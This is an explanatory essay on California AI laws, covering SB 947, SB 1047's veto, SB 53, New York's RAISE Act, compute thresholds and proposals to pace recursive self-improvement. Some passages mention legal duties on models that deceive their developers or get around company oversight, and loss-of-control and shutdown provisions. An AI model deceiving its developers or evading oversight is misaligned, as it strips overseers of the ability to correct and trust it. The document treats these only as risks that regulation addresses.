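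The Senate revived AB 1018 on 21 August 2026 with amendments that substantially narrowed it, according to the Orange County Business Council's bulletin *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). FastDemocracy's list of actions (2026) shows that senators amended the bill again on 28 August and that it was ready for a floor vote two days later. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead.

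According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, the last possible day, despite CalChamber's objections that its definitions were too broad. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, which deals with the treatment of existing workers. Parts of the labor movement had wanted to keep that subject out of AB 2930.

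The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, found no such ban in any other state. An employer that relies *primarily* on a system must have a person corroborate its output, tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision, and describe the data used if the worker asks. Employers also may not use these systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

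This would help the fired fast food worker in the labor coalition's example. It would help her less if her employer decided that the software was only one consideration among several, since the employer has to tell her only if it relied primarily on the software. The ban also would not help the rejected warehouse applicant, because it does not cover hiring.

Zweifel-Keegan's account fits the fate of AB 1018 well. AB 1018, another general bill, failed, while the narrower SB 947 passed. Newsom also signed AB 1883, a narrower bill on workplace surveillance, as Alajaji (2026) noted for the EFF in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. But AB 2930 died even though it covered only employment by then. Strong union backing may have mattered as much for SB 947 as its narrow scope. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported the signings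 as a win for organized labor.

Zweifel-Keegan's phrase "retreat to notice and choice" describes SB 947 less well. The law requires notice, but its central provision is a ban that benefits workers without requiring them to opt out of anything. California also has general rules on automated decisions despite the failure of AB 2930 and AB 1018, because the CPPA's rules apply well beyond employment. Those rules are much narrower than AB 2930 was in July 2024, which is consistent with what he wrote about shrinking ambitions, but they address more than a single harm.

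On chatbots, California followed the pattern he had described in other states. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, to sue. WilmerHale found no similar right to sue in the session's other AI and privacy bills, which leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

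## SB 1047, its veto and the frontier-model law that followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, in the same session in which AB 2930 failed. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have made the developers of the largest AI models responsible for keeping those models from causing disasters. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What SB 1047 would have required

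The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the two compute thresholds every year.

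SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

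Developers' duties began before training, when they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. A "full shutdown" meant stopping training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

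Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer could not release or use a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing such harm. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year, and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

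The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximums would be $50 million and $150 million.

A developer would not have been automatically liable if its model contributed to a disaster. Much would have depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would have judged this partly by the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that developers already owe this duty under tort law, the general law on compensation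 for harm. In their view, the bill mostly clarified this duty and gave the state power to act against companies that refused to test their models.

### The veto and the supporters' reply

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it after amendments. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, argued that AI laws should address demonstrated harms and that the science of AI safety was too young for the bill's technical requirements. She also argued that the shutdown duty would damage open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill's definition of a full shutdown partly addresses this concern. But a developer that released a model openly would still have had to take reasonable care over what others did with it, which might have discouraged some releases.

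Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he doubted that training cost and computing power were the right test. He warned that smaller models could be at least as dangerous as the ones covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He suggested looking instead at where companies deploy a system or whether it uses sensitive data. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* quotes his further objection, in his veto message, that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

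His alternative works well for a hiring tool, because the employer knows what the tool is for. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that one user in a million might ask for help with a weapon. The bill's supporters argued that developers were in the best position to prevent that kind of harm.

Wiener called the veto a setback, according to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* was angrier and accused the governor of ignoring his constituents. The supporters' best argument was that the bill only made existing voluntary commitments binding. Kohler and Klaus report that most developers had already agreed to similar testing and planning, in commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those commitments remained voluntary after the veto.

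The supporters' position on the threshold was weaker. The state agency could have lowered the compute figure but not the $100 million cost requirement, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law.

Zweifel-Keegan does not appear to have written about SB 1047 while it was pending or when Newsom vetoed it. His account of the bill came later, in the December 2026 column.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

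After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations |
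| Companies covered | Developers of covered models, and large cloud providers | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company chooses its methods, publishes them and must follow them |
| Ban on models posing unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
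| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's main requirement is that companies publish a safety framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that the framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, protects against it and responds to incidents. The law does not specify which standards or methods to use. It defines catastrophic risk roughly as the possibility that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes or loss of control.

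This is similar to the programs Zweifel-Keegan worked on at BBB National Programs, except that SB 53 requires the company to make a promise, though it leaves the company a lot of choice about what to promise. Lily Li told the IAPP that consumers might also use these disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over deceptive practices. The weakness of this arrangement is that a company can write a vague framework, which is easy to follow.

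Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add the results of their risk assessments and say what part outside evaluators played. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits to the bill in July 2025 but later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS.

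Singer and Phillips-Robins say developers generally have to report an incident only if it involves an injury, a death or a catastrophe, although they must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. They warn that governments may learn less because this threshold is high. SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers among employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, whereas SB 53 gives its new protections only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel for those employees.

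The two penalties are not directly comparable because SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that merely fails to publish or report required information. Still, $1 million is very little to a company that can spend hundreds of millions on one model.

### New York and the Sacramento Effect

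Zweifel-Keegan's most detailed work on SB 53 is *The new frontier*, an analysis he wrote with David Botero, a fellow at the IAPP. They compare the law with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and write that the two states at first disagreed over definitions, obligations and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe this as "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", the tendency of other states to copy California's laws or align with them.

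Some differences remain. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan mention California's whistleblower provisions and New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which CSIS gives as 72 hours.

New York probably moved down to California's standard, although the phrase "Sacramento Effect" may suggest that it moved up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the amendment, describes a New York bill that banned the deployment of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 has no such ban and much smaller fines. Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected California's law to help supporters of the New York bill, who could now argue that their state should at least match it. They also noted heavy industry lobbying against the bill. California's law may not have been the main reason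 New York weakened its bill, but it may have given the state a convenient standard to adopt.

In the December column, which he wrote alone, Zweifel-Keegan calls the New York and Illinois statutes "copycat laws". That is a fair description of New York's law as amended, but it fits Illinois's less well because, according to CSIS, Illinois requires the outside evaluations that California and New York dropped.

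### Regulating a model or the speed of development

In his December column, Zweifel-Keegan argues that developments in AI have already tested the assumptions behind these laws. One is that computing power shows which models are dangerous, but he writes that it does not correspond neatly to capability. Another is that a regulator can review a model at a few fixed points, such as its release. He thinks the pace of research and the risks that arise within and between releases have shown the limits of this approach. For example, a company might use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

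He cites a November report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It found that public evidence could not rule out AI research accelerating so drastically in the next couple of years that people could no longer understand and react to the risks of new systems. This supports his argument about speed, though failing to rule out such an acceleration is much weaker than predicting it.

His other main example is less relevant. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four popular AI platforms and obtained feasible plans for attacks. That is worrying, but it shows that safeguards on released products are inadequate, which supports stricter review before release as much as it supports controlling the pace of development.

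The newer proposals Zweifel-Keegan describes would regulate the development process more directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for risk assessments during training and internal use, evaluators stationed inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. A House bill, the RSI Safety Act, would require quarterly reports on how much of a company's research is automated and how closely people oversee it. Zweifel-Keegan compares such measures to "odometers and speed limits", but concedes that recursive self-improvement, which they are meant to control, "remains a loosely defined concept".

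He describes the older laws as treating a model like a finished object, which is only partly right. SB 1047's duties started before training, when there was no model to review. Its safety protocol also had to address the possibility of someone using a covered model to create another one in a dangerous way, which is close to the current worry about self-improvement. SB 53 requires large developers to assess models that only their own employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and to send the state periodic summaries. But neither measure made a company wait between one model and the next, or disclose how much of its research was done by AI, so the newer proposals are a real change in that respect.

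### Which models the compute threshold misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on the same day as the column. In it, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26.

SB 53 may still cover some of those models, because the law counts compute broadly. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the total includes pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. If Kaplan's figure covered only pretraining, the legal total could be much higher. But backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has clarified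 that the figure includes the later stages.

SB 53's compute count is cumulative, so if a company makes a new model by training an old one further, the old model's compute is included. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks Anthropic probably continues training existing models. If Kaplan's figures leave out the earlier training, some releases may exceed the threshold after all. The same commenter points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above it.

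Anthropic would then still be a large frontier developer and would need to publish a framework. But SB 53 requires the framework and the release reports to cover only frontier models. The company could legally release a model that advanced the state of the art without publishing the report the law was meant to guarantee, although it might publish one anyway.

This strongly supports Zweifel-Keegan's point about compute and Newsom's objection in 2024. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure, a year later. SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. The California Department of Technology will report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need to change, but only the legislature can change them. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned in October 2025 that more efficient training could put riskier models below the threshold. Their example was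 the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below it even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

### The case for keeping a simple threshold

A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A company can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but it may not know what the model can do until it has built and tested it. Clear limits on compute and revenue also confine SB 53 to a handful of firms, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes, so a startup can tell without a lawyer that the law doesn't apply to it. A numerical limit avoids most of the disputes over wording that Zweifel-Keegan foresaw in 2023 for the federal test of powerful models.

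The alternatives also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees advantages and three drawbacks in this, and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

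The speed of development is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are sensible, but outsiders depend on the company for the numbers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a study Anthropic commissioned from METR, which attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress to AI assistance. METR said the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for it.

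It is probably better to keep a compute threshold as a first filter and add a way to cover models that fall below it. The EU does roughly this, according to CSIS, with lower thresholds and a power to designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Designation would bring back some of the arguments over definitions that a numerical threshold avoids, but only for the models regulators designated.

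California may soon change its law. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, call for independent testing throughout training and deployment, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. In June, CSIS had concluded that the shutdown idea had lost support. The new version is stronger than SB 1047's, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but left them to write the conditions for doing so.

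Zweifel-Keegan notes that the recommendations build on California's existing framework. He says they form the first government report to outline how rules on models and rules on the pace of development could fit together. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.
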